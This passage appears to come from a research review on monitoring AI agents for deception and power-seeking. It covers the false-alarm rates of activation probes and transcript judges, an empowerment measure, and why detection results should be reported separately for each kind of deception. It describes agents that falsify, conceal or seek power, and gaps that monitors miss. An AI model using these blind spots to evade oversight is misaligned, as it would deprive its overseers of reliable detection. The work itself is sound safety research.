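Suppose the text monitor confirms 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the others. About 51 of the 57 correct alarms in the table's 2% row would remain, along with about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms, so 56% of the final alarms would be correct. This large improvement assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, but a harmless transcript that triggers one may also trigger the other. The pair would still miss nearly half of the bad cases, because the text monitor checks only the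 transcripts that the probe flags.

Raising an alarm when either monitor flags a case would catch more cases but also produce more false alarms. It would help most where the two monitors detect different things, such as when an agent's text looks innocent but its activations don't. *AgentDecept* can't show how often that happens, because its probe uses only the activations of another model processing the transcript, not the agent's own.

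Text monitors face the same base-rate problem. The judge in *SysAdmin* wrongly flagged 11 of 2,760 harmless tasks, or 0.4%. If one task in 1,000 involved power-seeking, only about 20% of the judge's alarms would be correct, even if it caught every case. It is unclear whether it does, because people checked only a sample of the tasks it had cleared.

Another external signal is how much control an agent has gained. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a measure of an agent's influence over its environment that needs no labelled examples of power-seeking. The measure could pick out agents for closer review, but as the paper acknowledges, high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power. An agent doing its assigned job as an administrator also has a lot of influence.

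### Reporting results for each concept

An average can hide a monitor's main weakness. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe on unfamiliar data scored 0.722 when they pooled the role-play examples with the other test set. That is close to its score on role-play alone, because 742 of the examples were role-play and only 54 were not. The pooled score therefore underestimates the probe on the other kind of deception, and it doesn't show which kind the probe detects less well.

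Reporting results separately for each kind of behaviour requires enough cases of each, and these are hard to collect when the behaviour is rare. *AgentDecept*'s combined score covers falsification, concealment and equivocation, but 37 of its 39 positive transcripts were falsification. The score therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the probes would catch an agent that hides a problem without making a false claim. For each kind of power-seeking act, a useful report would give the number of cases tested, the share caught and the number of false alarms per day of normal use.
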